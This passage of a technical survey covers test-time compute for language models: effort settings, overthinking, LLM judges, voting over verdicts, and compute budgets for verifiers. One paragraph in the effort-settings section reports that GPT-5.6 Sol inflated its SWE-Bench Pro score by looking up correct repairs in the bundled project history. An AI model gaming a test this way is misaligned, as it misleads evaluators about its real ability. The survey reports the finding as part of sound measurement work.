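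The table compares each benchmark's usual token budget with the one in the study. The gain per tenfold increase is the gain divided by the base-10 logarithm of the factor by which the budget grew. McFadyen and colleagues treat a curve as flat if the gain over the last doubling of the budget is less than one point per tenfold increase.

| Benchmark | Usual budget | Tested budget | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase | Still rising at the end |
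|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (expert mathematics) | 1M | 10M | 11.7 | 12 | mostly the newer models |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3M | 10M | 1.3 | 9 | all six models |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64K | 5M | 11.9 | 6 | one of six without feedback |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | 16M | 30M | 0.3 | 1 | mixed |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16K | 10M | 0.3 | 0.1 | none |

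McFadyen and colleagues conclude that raising the token budget above its usual level would improve scores little on either software benchmark. Their SWE-Bench Pro results fit this conclusion, but on TerminalBench they raised the budget by a factor of only 1.4, and scores improved at close to the same rate as on FrontierMath. The FrontierMath rate is uncertain because it is based on 12 problems and varied widely between models. On a related set of 71 hacking challenges, all ten models tested were still improving at 50 million tokens.

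Part of the gain on Humanity's Last Exam comes from feedback that a user with an unsolved question would not have. Models that were told whether their submissions were correct gained 15.5 points from the larger budget, while those that were not told gained 8.3.

The team also examined why newer models do better with these budgets, using three measures. Reach is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two attempts, reliability is the share of attempts that succeed on those tasks, and efficiency is the number of output tokens per solution. Reach grew with each generation on all six benchmarks in this analysis, and reliability grew on all except HealthBench. Efficiency improved on only four. Newer models thus gained mainly by solving harder tasks more consistently, so a test with a small budget could miss much of their progress.

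### Effort settings in late 2026

Current models mostly score higher with more reasoning effort, but the gains shrink as effort increases. The testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.1 scored 58 on the company's index of mixed benchmarks at low effort and 66 at maximum effort, where it used 11 times as many output tokens. Going from the second-highest setting to the highest added one point and raised the cost per task from $2.72 to $3.76.

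Artificial Analysis lists scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at five settings. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the model's results on a set of interactive puzzle environments, using two kinds of surrounding software. One carries forward only the notes the model selects, and the other preserves the model's reasoning between requests.

| Effort | Artificial Analysis index | ARC-AGI-3, notes only | ARC-AGI-3, reasoning preserved |
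|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 43 | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 52 | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 55 | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 55 | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 57 | 62.7% | 98.6% |

On the index, maximum effort scored only two points above high effort. On ARC-AGI-3, effort made a large difference when the model had to rely on its notes and almost none when the software preserved its reasoning. With notes only, maximum effort was also the cheapest setting, probably because the model needed fewer steps. The whole test cost about $26,000 at maximum effort and $38,000 at low effort.

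Some models get worse at higher reasoning-effort settings. In *CaveBench* (2026), a test of physical reasoning, GPT-6.1 Sol's score rose from 59.5% at low effort to 74.0% at high, while Gemini 3.8 Flash's fell from 21.5% at medium to 8.0% at high. Gemini's reasoning grew by only 9%, so length alone is unlikely to explain the drop. *CLASHarness* (2026), which tests models that operate a computer, found that high effort helped five of ten models, left four unchanged and harmed one, Gemini 3.5 Flash, which often used up its 20 permitted steps in repetitive loops.

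Higher effort can also raise a score without better reasoning. Sun and colleagues found that the files for SWE-Bench Pro included the project history, which could reveal the correct repair. GPT-5.6 Sol looked it up on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at extra high. When the researchers removed the history and restricted network access, the model's success rate at extra high effort fell from 77.3% to 59.1%.

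On tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol solved at every setting, the average cost still rose from $0.27 to $1.24. Much of the increase came from longer sequences of calls, each reprocessing the earlier text. Switching reasoning off did not reliably save money. On the tasks GPT-5.6 Luna always solved, it made four times as many calls with reasoning off as at low effort, and cost 4.6 times as much.

### Overthinking

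Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *When More Thinking Hurts*, measured diminishing returns in finer steps. They used budget forcing on two 32-billion-parameter models from early 2025, s1-32B and a version of DeepSeek-R1, with budgets from 500 to 16,000 tokens. These are the results for the DeepSeek model on 60 AIME problems:

| Budget range | Reported gain per 500 tokens | Accuracy at the end of the range |
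|---|---|---|
| 0.5K to 2K | +3.2 | 37.8% |
| 2K to 4K | +1.8 | 46.5% |
| 4K to 6K | +0.9 | 50.2% |
| 6K to 8K | +0.9 | 53.8% |
| 8K to 12K | +0.1 | 55.8% |
| 12K to 16K | −0.3 | 54.9% |

The best budget was larger for harder problems. On MATH-500, a set of graded mathematics problems, accuracy peaked at about 1,000 tokens for the easiest level and 7,500 for the hardest. Zhou and colleagues also read 80 responses in which the model went from a correct answer to a wrong one. In 54, it had explicitly reconsidered and rejected the correct answer. In one counting problem, it found the correct answer, 220, then raised the possibility of overcounting and changed the answer to 198.

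The general shape is plausible, but the figures are hard to reconcile. A loss of 0.3 points per 500 tokens would add up to 2.4 points between 12K and 16K, but accuracy fell by only 0.9 points, or about half a problem. From 12K onwards, the study also counts 79 changes from right to wrong and 24 from wrong to right, a net loss of 55 answers. On 60 problems, that would have lowered accuracy by about 92 points.

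Zhou and colleagues tried to rule out budget forcing as the cause by examining responses that were long without it. Those responses were less accurate, but they also came mostly from harder problems, so the check does not separate the effect of length from that of difficulty.

Newer models do not share the turning point at 12K. Without forcing, Qwen3.5-4B gained 13 points on the same two years of AIME when its limit rose from 32K to 64K. Stronger models sometimes lose accuracy at the top of their range. According to *The Reasoning Tax* (2026), GPT-5.2 lost half a point on LiveCodeBench between medium and extra high effort. Sun and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 76 Terminal-Bench tasks at high effort and 73 at extra high, losing eight and gaining five. They ran each task only once per setting, and repeated runs on another benchmark showed reversals about as often as chance would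 produce. The evidence from current models strongly supports diminishing returns, but not a general decline beyond some fixed length.

Even where longer reasoning helps, splitting the same tokens among several shorter responses may help more. Iacobacci, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Increasing the Thinking Budget is Not All You Need*, gave Qwen3-8B 24,000 reasoning tokens per problem. The model solved 66.7% of AIME 2024 with one long response, and 80.0% with three shorter responses and a call that combined them into one answer. The difference is only four problems, and two weaker models benefited less or not at all. The single response was also forced to continue until it reached its budget, which probably put it at a disadvantage.

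### When reasoning improves a verdict

Most studies of judges compare reasoning with no reasoning, so they do not show where the returns from longer reasoning diminish. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) had Qwen3 models choose the better of two responses from RewardBench, a collection of such comparisons. The table gives the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy and its compute relative to a judge that does not reason. The last column is for a judge that received a written list of criteria but did not reason.

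| Category | No reasoning | Reasoning | Relative compute of reasoning | Criteria only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 95.1% | 96.1% | 1.5 | 93.2% |
| Difficult chat | 60.1% | 78.8% | 1.9 | 68.9% |
| Safety | 84.2% | 87.7% | 1.5 | 95.3% |
| Mathematics and code | 77.1% | 96.1% | 2.5 | 78.5% |

Reasoning helped most on tasks where the judge had something to work out. Ordinary chat left little room for improvement. Safety judgments depend on a policy, such as what counts as a proper refusal, which a judge cannot derive by thinking longer. Giving the judge the criteria worked better for safety and cost only about 1.3 times as much as the baseline.

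Reasoning also made verdicts harder to sway. When Jayarao and colleagues padded the worse response with extra words, the judge's consistency was 83% with reasoning and 74% without.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Is Not Free*, found a similar division on three benchmarks with Qwen3 judges. The extra tokens helped most on mathematics and coding, and produced small gains or losses on safety and knowledge questions. Their examples suggest that reasoning helps by letting a judge check intermediate steps, but is redundant when the better response is obvious, as with a short factual answer. It can also do harm by bringing in considerations that the question did not call for. To limit token use, they trained a router that turns the judge's reasoning on or off for each comparison.

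The kind of reasoning matters too. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Length Scaling*, trained 8-billion-parameter judges on two kinds of written rationale. A breadth rationale merges several independent assessments to cover more criteria, such as clarity and tone. A depth rationale first solves the task and then judges the responses against that solution. After fine-tuning and RL, average accuracy across five benchmarks was as follows:

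| Rationales in fine-tuning | Preference tasks | Correctness tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Unstructured | 68.9% | 76.4% |
| Breadth only | 71.0% | 71.5% |
| Depth only | 71.0% | 77.7% |
| Breadth for preference, depth for correctness | 72.6% | 78.7% |

Breadth alone lowered accuracy by nearly five points on correctness tasks, where covering more criteria does not reveal a mistake in a calculation. Before RL, depth alone had also lowered accuracy on preference tasks, from 68.2% to 65.9%, but RL removed that loss. Both kinds of rationale add to an ordinary assessment, so too little reasoning probably does not explain either drop. A judge of mathematics seems to gain more from solving the problem than from considering more criteria.

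## Sampling several verdicts on the same answer

The number of verdicts is easier to test cleanly than the length of reasoning. Researchers collect many verdicts on a fixed set of answers, draw smaller groups from that pool, and combine each group by voting or averaging. In most of these tests, accuracy rises quickly over the first few verdicts and is nearly flat by about 32.

### Where accuracy levels off

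*Heimdall* contains the most thorough measurement. For each of the 30 problems in AIME 2024 and the 30 in AIME 2025, Shi and Jin sampled 64 solutions and then 64 verdicts on every solution, or 122,880 verdicts per year. For each group size, they drew 2,048 random groups of verdicts and took the majority in each. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 94.5% to about 97.5% and then levelled off, so voting removed slightly more than half of the errors. On AIME 2025 it levelled off at about 96.0%. With voting, the verifier accepted a smaller share of wrong solutions and rejected a smaller share of correct ones, so it did not just become stricter or more lenient.

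Shi and Jin attribute the remaining errors to biases in the model that more verdicts cannot remove. In the jury model, these errors are solutions that most verdicts get wrong. At the plateau, they make up about 48 of the 1,920 solutions for 2024 and 77 of the 1,920 for 2025. They are not spread evenly across problems. Heimdall failed 17 times out of 64 on one problem that the solving model got right 67% of the time, so a problem can be fairly easy to solve and still hard to verify.

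Some of these biases come from the limits of the underlying model. In a larger test with 256 solutions per problem, four problems had only one correct solution each. Even with 64 verdicts per solution, Heimdall identified the correct one for just one of the four. The other three involve spatial reasoning, a weakness of the model that Shi and Jin started from. Biases can also come from the input, because Heimdall reads only the summary that the solving model writes after its reasoning. Some summaries jump to the answer in a single sentence, so every verdict on them is made without seeing the steps in between.

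Sampling more verdicts brings diminishing returns even when most verdicts are right, because the extra ones rarely change the majority. Adding two verdicts to an odd number can change the majority only if it was ahead by one vote. If each verdict is right 90% of the time, the margin is that narrow in 27% of cases with three verdicts, 8% with five and 3% with seven.

*Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) makes the same point about replacing one vote in a panel of different judges. With seven judges on two sets of programming problems, consulting an extra verifier in 16.2% of cases raised accuracy from 82.4% to 85.6%. A system can save verdicts by stopping when the first few agree and sampling more when they are split, but it would still miss errors on which all the verdicts agree.

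### Choosing among several answers

Verdicts can also be used to rank answers, and pass@k is the highest accuracy that ranking can reach. Zhang, Guo and colleagues tested this in competitive programming with eight candidate programs per problem and no revision. Raising the number of verdicts per program from one to eight increased accuracy from about 0.43 to 0.48. Pass@8 was about 0.54, so the extra verdicts closed roughly 45% of the gap between single-verdict accuracy and pass@8. On the 456 test problems, that is about 23 more problems solved. On about 27 others, the system chose a wrong program although a correct one was available.

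Part of the gain comes from breaking ties. With one verdict per program, all accepted programs have the same score, and the system picks one at random. Suppose one of the eight programs is correct and the verifier accepts it 95% of the time, while it accepts each wrong program 20% of the time. The system then picks the correct program 49% of the time with one verdict per program, and more than 99% of the time with eight independent verdicts.

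With eight verdicts, the real system stayed well below its ceiling, whereas it would have come close if all wrong programs were this easy to tell apart. This suggests that the verifier accepts some wrong programs about as often as correct ones. If one of the seven wrong programs also had an acceptance rate of 95%, the system would pick the correct program only half the time, even with unlimited verdicts. Zhang, Guo and colleagues likewise conclude that the verifier's skill is the main bottleneck, and suggest training it for longer and on more varied data.

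Mahdavi and colleagues found a similar plateau when selecting proofs. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote eight proofs for each of 60 problems, and the researchers chose among them by the judge's average score. Selection stopped improving somewhere between 20 and 32 verdicts per proof, though they tested up to 45.

Mixing judges did not raise performance past the plateau. When the team averaged the scores of different models, the mixture usually did no better than its best member. A weaker judge adds errors, and different models share many errors, as Kohli found with a panel of nine judges. The one exception was a mixture that included an 8-billion-parameter model trained by RL on proofs from the same collection as the test. Mahdavi and colleagues think this model helped because it had adapted to that kind of proof and so complemented the others. If so, the benefit would probably be smaller on unfamiliar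 proofs.

### Which judges gain from sampling

Judges differ widely in how much they gain. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *VideoRewardBench*, tested models that choose the better of two responses to a question about a video. They sampled up to nine verdicts on each of 1,563 pairs and took the majority:

| Judge | Training | Gain from 1 to 9 verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Reward (7B) | RL as a judge | 14.3 points |
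| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | general | 10.6 points |
| LLaVA-Critic-7B | fine-tuned as a judge | 6.7 points |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | general | 5.5 points |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | general | 0.9 points |

Voting improved R1-Reward by 14.3 points and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the model it was trained from, by 5.5. R1-Reward may have gained more because it had more room to improve, not because RL makes voting more useful. With a single verdict and no randomness, it was right 39.0% of the time, against 54.6% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. When Zhang, Zhao and colleagues continued to 21 verdicts, both models approached about the same limit, so voting made up for what R1-Reward had lost on single verdicts but didn't take it past its starting model.

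An accuracy of 39% is lower than random guessing would give, which suggests a problem besides poor judgment, such as answers in an unusable format. The researchers also swapped the order of the two responses in half of the samples. Some judges favor whichever response comes first, and swapping lets those errors cancel out. The gains may therefore come from the swapping as well as from the number of verdicts. The largest model's gain was 2 points with five verdicts but only 0.9 points with nine.

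Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, provide a better comparison, because they built several judges from the same 27-billion-parameter model, Gemma 2. Their own judge, DeepSeek-GRM, writes principles suited to the question, criticizes each response in light of them, and gives each a score from 1 to 10. Repeated verdicts are combined by adding up the scores. The table gives average results on four benchmarks, mostly measured as the share of cases in which the judge picked the best response:

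| Judge | One verdict, most likely tokens | One verdict, random sampling | Eight verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted, no DeepSeek-GRM training | 67.8 | 67.0 | 67.6 |
| CLoud (written critique, then a numerical score) | 68.7 | 68.5 | 68.8 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, fine-tuning only | 68.8 | 67.8 | 69.3 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, fine-tuning and RL | 69.9 | 67.9 | 70.6 |

Here, too, the judge trained by RL gained the most, 2.7 points. With one randomly sampled verdict, it was only 0.1 points ahead of the version without RL, but with eight verdicts it led by 1.3. Unlike R1-Reward, it also finished ahead of the judge it started from. CLoud gained little because voting helps only when the verdicts vary, and its scores hardly varied even though its written critiques did.

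Going from 8 to 32 verdicts raised DeepSeek-GRM's reported average only from 70.6 to 71.0, but the four benchmark scores listed for 32 verdicts average 70.8. Liu and colleagues gained more by training a second model to predict which verdicts were sound and adding up only the half it rated highest. This raised the average to 72.0 with 8 verdicts and 72.8 with 32. Using only the top-rated verdict of the 32 gave 71.5, slightly better than adding up all of them.

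### Temperature and the right baseline

The table's first two columns differ only in temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is. At a temperature of 0, known as greedy decoding, the model always takes the most likely token, so all the verdicts would in principle be the same. A higher temperature makes the verdicts differ, which voting requires, but it also tends to make each one worse. DeepSeek-GRM scored 2.0 points lower at a temperature of 0.5 than with greedy decoding. Voting over eight verdicts then added 2.7 points, most of which offset the loss from random sampling, for a net gain of 0.7 points over greedy decoding.

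Whether voting seems worthwhile depends on the baseline. All four judges do better with eight verdicts than with one sampled verdict. But compared with one greedy verdict, which is generated without randomness, the prompted judge is 0.2 points worse with eight verdicts, and CLoud is only 0.1 points better. The greedy verdict is the relevant comparison for a user who could run the judge once that way.

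Voting over several verdicts can fail to help when the temperature is too high or too low. In the video study, LLaVA-Critic-72B never matched its greedy result at a temperature of 1.0, even with nine verdicts, but surpassed it with nine verdicts at 0.5. An earlier benchmark of image judges had found no benefit from voting. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues attribute this to its settings, a temperature of 0.2 with sampling limited to the top 20% of the probability mass, which made the verdicts almost identical. They found 1.0 suitable for most of their judges, but the best temperature has to be found for each model.

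The verifiers that Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues fine-tuned for grade-school mathematics beat the greedy baseline with just two verdicts per answer, at all three model sizes. These models had learned to check a narrow kind of problem, so their random errors were probably easier to average out than those of a general judge.

### Averaging against majority voting

A majority vote counts only which response each verdict prefers, while an average also reflects by how much. Suppose a judge scores responses A and B three times and gives 6 against 5, 6 against 5, and 3 against 9. A wins the vote two to one, but B has the higher average, about 6.3 against 5. Averaging gives the better result if the judge caught a serious error in A the third time that it had missed the first two times, but the majority vote is safer if the third verdict was a mistake.

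Averaging scores has matched or beaten majority voting in the few direct comparisons. In the video study, the judge MM-RLHF-Reward writes a critique and then gives a numerical score. Majority voting did not improve its accuracy, but adding up the scores from seven runs raised it from 54.5% to 56.5%. The prompted judge in Liu and colleagues' study scored 67.6 with eight ordinary votes and 68.1 when the votes were weighted by its token probabilities. These differences are small, but using the scores takes almost no extra compute once the verdicts have been generated. Averages are also more useful for ranking because they produce fewer ties.

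### Flawed proofs that voting keeps accepting

The clearest failure of voting involves GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model in 2025. Mahdavi and colleagues wanted to automate grading proofs written by a weaker model, GPT-OSS-120B. They collected 24 attempts at each of the two hardest problems they used from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. All 48 proofs contained critical errors, yet GPT-5 accepted seven. Neither taking the majority of five verdicts nor giving GPT-5 a correct solution for comparison fixed this.

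GPT-5 accepted 7 of the 48 flawed proofs, a false-acceptance rate of 14.6%. If each verdict were independent and had a 14.6% chance of accepting any flawed proof, a majority vote of five would accept only 2.5% of them, or about one proof. Since voting did not help, GPT-5 probably accepted certain flawed proofs on most verdicts and usually rejected the rest.

GPT-5 was right about 41 of the 48 proofs, or 85%, which sounds respectable. But none of the proofs it accepted were correct. The next table applies the same false-acceptance rate to larger sets of proofs and assumes that GPT-5 accepts 95% of the correct ones, which this test could not measure:

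| Correct proofs per 1,000 | Correct proofs accepted | Flawed proofs accepted | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 475 | 73 | 87% |
| 100 | 95 | 131 | 42% |
| 50 | 48 | 139 | 26% |
| 10 | 10 | 144 | 6% |

When only one proof in a hundred is correct, about 15 of every 16 accepted proofs are flawed. Accepting every correct proof would barely change this. To reach a precision of 90%, the false-acceptance rate would have to fall from an estimated 14.6% to about 0.1%. That estimate is rough because it rests on 48 proofs of only two problems, and newer models may well do better. But even a low false-acceptance rate matters for systems that sample many attempts at very hard problems, because correct proofs are this rare there.

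A stricter threshold does not necessarily solve the problem. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) tested up to 64 verdicts per proof, using the rejection threshold that caught the most flawed proofs while rejecting no more than 5% of correct ones. With one of the judge models, 16 verdicts caught 41.4% of the flawed proofs in the Putnam100 set, and 64 verdicts caught 39.7%. In a second set, FirstProof-Eval, it caught 35.6% with either 16 or 64 verdicts.

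About 60% or more of the flawed proofs therefore got through, and quadrupling the number of verdicts made no useful difference. The small drop on Putnam100 may be due to chance, because each point on the curve comes from a single group of verdicts rather than an average over many groups. The researchers also set the threshold using the same proofs they used to measure the result, so it would probably do slightly worse on new proofs.

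### When one verdict finds the error

A majority vote discards a correct objection if most verdicts don't mention the flaw. Mahdavi and colleagues noticed that at least one sampled verdict often identified the mistake. They therefore had the judge compare its own written verdicts and choose the best one, repeated this process, and took the majority of five such choices. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, precision on proofs rose from 46% with ordinary voting to 54%, while recall fell from 99% to 91%. With a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, precision rose from 22% to 31% and recall fell from nearly 100% to 94%.

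The method did not help choose the best of several proofs, possibly because a few objections already lower a proof's average score and therefore its rank. In a majority vote on a single proof, the same objections have no effect.

Rejecting an answer on any single objection makes a verifier too strict. Mahdavi and colleagues also tried splitting each proof into steps, judging the steps separately, and accepting the proof only if every step passed. On 429 competition proofs, precision rose from 73.6% to 89.4%, but recall fell from 78.5% to 36.4% and overall accuracy fell from 89.1% to 85.1%. This fits the earlier calculation for a 100-step solution, in which rare false alarms added up.

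Objections may be more trustworthy when they are nearly unanimous. Shi and Jin ran Heimdall eight times on each of 8,192 machine-written mathematics problems with solutions, and it confidently rejected nearly half of them. They checked ten of the cases that all eight verdicts had rejected, and all ten were flawed, but a sample that small is compatible with an error rate of up to about 26%.

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, deal with false alarms by checking the verifier's objections. Their verifier lists its objections to a proof and gives a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. To label proofs automatically, they sample many of these verdicts, then sample further verdicts on whether each objection is valid. An objection counts only if most of the further verdicts confirm it. The proof receives the lowest score given if enough confirmed objections support that score, and a 1 if no objection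 is confirmed. Other cases go to human experts or are discarded.

This procedure makes better use of repeated sampling than a majority vote when errors are hard to spot. If a verifier has only a 5% chance of finding a particular flaw each time it gives a verdict, a majority vote will almost certainly miss the flaw, but at least one of 64 independent verdicts will identify it 96% of the time. Without the second check, false alarms would accumulate too. If the verifier had a 2% chance of objecting to a sound proof each time, only 27% of sound proofs would get through 64 verdicts without an objection.

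For the hardest competition problems, Shao and colleagues started with 64 proofs and 64 verdicts on each. The system used some of the objections to revise the proofs with the highest average scores, and repeated this until one proof passed all 64 verdicts or it had completed 16 rounds. Human experts then graded the best proofs. The system fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and 11 of the 12 from the 2024 Putnam competition, and the proofs for the solved problems had passed all 64 verdicts. A proof has an even chance of passing all 64 only if each verdict accepts it about 99% of the time, so the verifier must have very rarely rejected these proofs by mistake. Shao and colleagues do not compare this with a search that used fewer verdicts per proof, so it is unclear how many of the 64 were necessary.

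## Splitting a fixed compute budget between answers, verdicts and revisions

Most tests of repeated verdicts keep the answers fixed and measure how much extra verdicts improve the judgment. When the compute budget is fixed, each verdict uses tokens that could have gone into another answer or into revising an existing one. More verdicts are worthwhile only if they raise accuracy more than using the same tokens for answers or revisions would.

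### What a verdict costs

A language model performs about twice as many arithmetic operations per generated token as it has parameters, so compute is proportional to the token count introduced earlier. If a verdict is λ times as long as an answer, dividing that count by the length of one answer gives the cost of S answers with V verdicts on each, in units of one answer:

C = S(1 + λV)

Generating 16 answers and 32 verdicts on each, with each verdict twice as long as an answer, takes as much compute as generating 16 × (1 + 2 × 32) = 1,040 answers without verdicts. Comparing this method with a majority vote over only 16 answers would leave out the compute used for verdicts, which is more than 98% of the total.

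Verdicts can be much shorter than answers. In the competitive-programming system of Zhang, Guo and colleagues, an answer takes about 60,000 tokens and a verdict about 10,000, so λ, the ratio of verdict tokens to answer tokens, is roughly 1/6. Sixteen answers with eight verdicts each use about as many tokens as 37 answers alone.

The formula assumes that the answers and verdicts come from one model or from two of the same size. It leaves out the compute for reading each answer before judging it, and it assigns the same compute to every token.

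### Verdicts against a larger vote

In *When To Solve, When To Verify*, Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025) used this formula to compare best-of-N with self-consistency, which needs no verdicts. In their main experiment, Llama 3.1 8B solved 128 problems from the MATH collection, and a copy of the model, fine-tuned on checks written by GPT-4o, judged the solutions. With 32 verdicts per solution, best-of-N matched self-consistency using a quarter as many solutions. But once the verdicts counted towards the budget, self-consistency was better at low budgets, and best-of-N needed eight times the compute to match it.

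Self-consistency stopped improving at around 128 solutions, after which verification could overtake it. The verifier's best result was 3.8% above self-consistency's best and took 128 times the compute. The largest combination in the experiment, 256 solutions with 32 verdicts each, uses as much compute as 16,640 solutions, or 130 times as much as 128 solutions. The verifier therefore seems to have needed nearly all the sampled solutions and verdicts to achieve the full gain.

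They repeated the comparison with other models and tests:

| Model and verifier | Test | λ | Compute to match self-consistency | Compute for the largest reported gain | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | MATH | 2 | 8× | 128× | 3.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, fine-tuned | MATH | 2 | 64× | 512× | 5.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | AIME 2024 | 2 | 16× | 256× | nearly double |
| Llama 3.3 70B, prompted | MATH | 1 | 4× | 64× | 1.7% |
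| Llama 3.3 70B, prompted | GPQA Diamond | 1 | not reported | 256× | 2.5% |
| QwQ-32B, prompted | AIME 2025 | 1 | 4× | 16× | 2.5% |

Verification helped most on hard problems. On the hardest level of MATH, it improved on self-consistency by up to 30% in relative terms. Self-consistency picks the most common answer, so it fails whenever that answer is wrong, which happens more often on hard problems. A good verifier can still pick out a correct answer that appears only once.

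QwQ-32B is the only model in the table that learned to reason at length through RL. As with the other models, self-consistency was ahead at low budgets and verification at high ones, but the compute multiples were much smaller than the 8 and 128 of the main experiment. Verification might therefore become worthwhile at lower budgets for reasoning models. However, the ordinary Llama 70B model also needed only four times the compute to match self-consistency, and both comparisons set λ to 1 instead of 2. A gain of 2.5% on AIME 2025 is less than one problem, since the test has only 30.

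The values of λ are also rough, because Singhi and colleagues took them from the generation limits. These were 1,024 tokens for a solution and 2,048 for a verdict in the fine-tuned setup, and 32,768 for both with QwQ-32B. If QwQ's verdicts were on average half as long as its solutions, verification with many verdicts would use about half as much compute as the comparison assumes. If the verdicts were longer than the solutions, it would use more than assumed.

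Self-consistency is rarely an option for programs or proofs, so the alternative to sampling more verdicts is usually to generate more candidates for the same verifier or to revise existing ones.

### Dividing the budget between answers and verdicts

To find the best split for each budget, Singhi and colleagues sampled up to 128 solutions per problem and up to 128 verdicts per solution. They then fitted power laws to the best combinations for Llama 3.1 8B:

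best S ∝ C^0.57, best V ∝ C^0.39

For one model, when the budget grows 16-fold, the best number of answers grows about 4.9-fold and the best number of verdicts per answer about threefold. For the Qwen model, the best number of answers grew as the budget to the power 0.75, and the best number of verdicts per answer as the budget to the power 0.32. The corresponding exponents for the 70-billion-parameter Llama were 0.69 and 0.43. Singhi and colleagues conclude that the number of answers should grow 1.5 to 2 times as fast as the number of verdicts, as measured by the ratio of the exponents, although that ratio is about 2.3 for Qwen.

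Answers should probably get the larger share of the budget, because verdicts can't select a correct answer that was never sampled. But using very few verdicts per answer also worked poorly. In most of these experiments, good results took at least 32 verdicts per answer, whereas stronger verifiers get most of their gain from the first few. Singhi and colleagues suspect that their individual verdicts were noisy.

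A comparison of two verifiers supports this explanation. The fine-tuned Llama 8B verifier reached the same accuracy as the prompted one with up to 16 times less compute, even though each of its verdicts was counted as twice as long. The multiples in the table are therefore specific to the verifiers used, which all date from 2024 or early 2025, and should fall as verifiers improve.

### Combining verdicts with votes

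Best-of-N picks the highest-scoring answer regardless of how many answers agree, so a single wrong answer with a very high score can make the result wrong. This weakness was already known in 2021, when Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI reported in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* that accuracy rose as their verifier chose among more solutions, up to about 400, and then fell.

A weighted vote reduces this risk by adding up the scores of all the solutions that reach the same final answer. *Heimdall* describes a related rule, pessimistic selection, which averages the verdicts for each distinct answer and subtracts a penalty if there are few of them. Let N be the number of solutions, M the number of verdicts on each, Nᵢ the number of solutions that reach answer i, and rᵢ the share of verdicts on those solutions that accept. The system returns the answer with the highest value of

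rᵢ − α × ln(N × M) / (Nᵢ × M + 1)

Shi and Jin set α to 0.1. Suppose there are 16 solutions with 4 verdicts each. One solution reaches answer A, and all 4 verdicts accept it. Eight solutions reach answer B, and 30 of their 32 verdicts accept. The scores are

A: 1 − 0.1 × ln(64) / 5 ≈ 0.917

B: 0.938 − 0.1 × ln(64) / 33 ≈ 0.925

B wins narrowly, although A has the higher acceptance rate. With 64 verdicts per solution and the same acceptance rates, A wins by 0.989 to 0.936. The rule relies on agreement among solutions when there are few verdicts and on the verifier when there are many. A very large α turns the rule into an ordinary majority vote.

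Shi and Jin tested the rule on AIME 2025 with solutions from a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, which was right 54.2% of the time with a single solution. Pessimistic selection reached 70.0% with 16 times the compute. Majority voting without a verifier also levels off at 70%, so at this budget the verifier only matched the best that voting can do. With 256 solutions and 64 verdicts on each, accuracy rose to 83.3%, a gain of four problems. That takes 16,640 responses per problem, about a thousand times as many as the smaller budget.

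The best split in these experiments also favoured solutions over verdicts. As the budget grew, the numbers of solutions and verdicts both had to rise, but the number of solutions had to rise more often because correct solutions to the hardest problems were rare. Grouping solutions by final answer helped even with many verdicts, since different solutions can reach the same answer. Proofs don't get this benefit because they have no final answer to group by.

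### Verdicts that take a single token

If λ is close to zero, the equal-compute objection to verdicts largely disappears. In *Putting the Value Back in RL*, Sareen, Moss and colleagues (2025) trained one model both to solve problems and to answer Yes or No on whether a solution is correct. For both tasks, they trained it on the solutions it wrote during RL, which were already labelled right or wrong. Its probability of Yes is the score, so a verdict involves no written reasoning.

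On a set of 500 MATH problems, weighted voting with this model was 8 to 32 times as efficient as the same procedure with a model that had received only ordinary RL. The ordinary model also judged its own solutions with a single Yes or No, but it had not been trained to do so. The experiment therefore shows that training a model to give one-word verdicts is worthwhile, but it did not test whether those verdicts beat reasoned ones. In a stricter comparison, which used solutions from the original model before any RL, weighting the solutions by the trained verifier's scores beat a plain majority vote by 5%.

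Training one model to both solve problems and verify answers can make it worse at solving problems. With GRPO, giving verification more weight raised the model's verification accuracy from about 50% to 80% but lowered the share of problems it solved from about 54% to 35%. Another RL algorithm avoided most of that loss.

In *One-Token Verification for Reasoning Correctness Estimation*, Zhuang, Wang and colleagues (2026) scored solutions while the model was still writing them. A model stores intermediate results for every token to avoid recomputing them. The method inserts a special token that reads these results and outputs an estimated probability that the solution will turn out correct. It also adds a small set of weights that are active only for that token, so the model otherwise solves problems exactly as before.

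Training needs only the correctness of each final answer. For token t of a solution with T tokens, the target score is

target = 0.5 + (y − 0.5) × t / T

where y is 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one. The target starts at complete uncertainty and moves in a straight line towards the outcome.

These are the results for Qwen3-4B-Instruct. All the methods except the first start with 128 solutions, and the weighted votes discard the lower-scoring half:

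| Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| One solution | 60.3% | 46.7% |
| Majority vote | 75.4% | 66.5% |
| Vote weighted by the untrained model's probability of Yes | 79.1% | 66.7% |
| Vote weighted by one-token scores | 83.3% | 69.3% |
| Best-of-128 by one-token scores | 73.4% | 53.9% |
| Dropping the worse half every 300 tokens | 67.0% | 49.0% |
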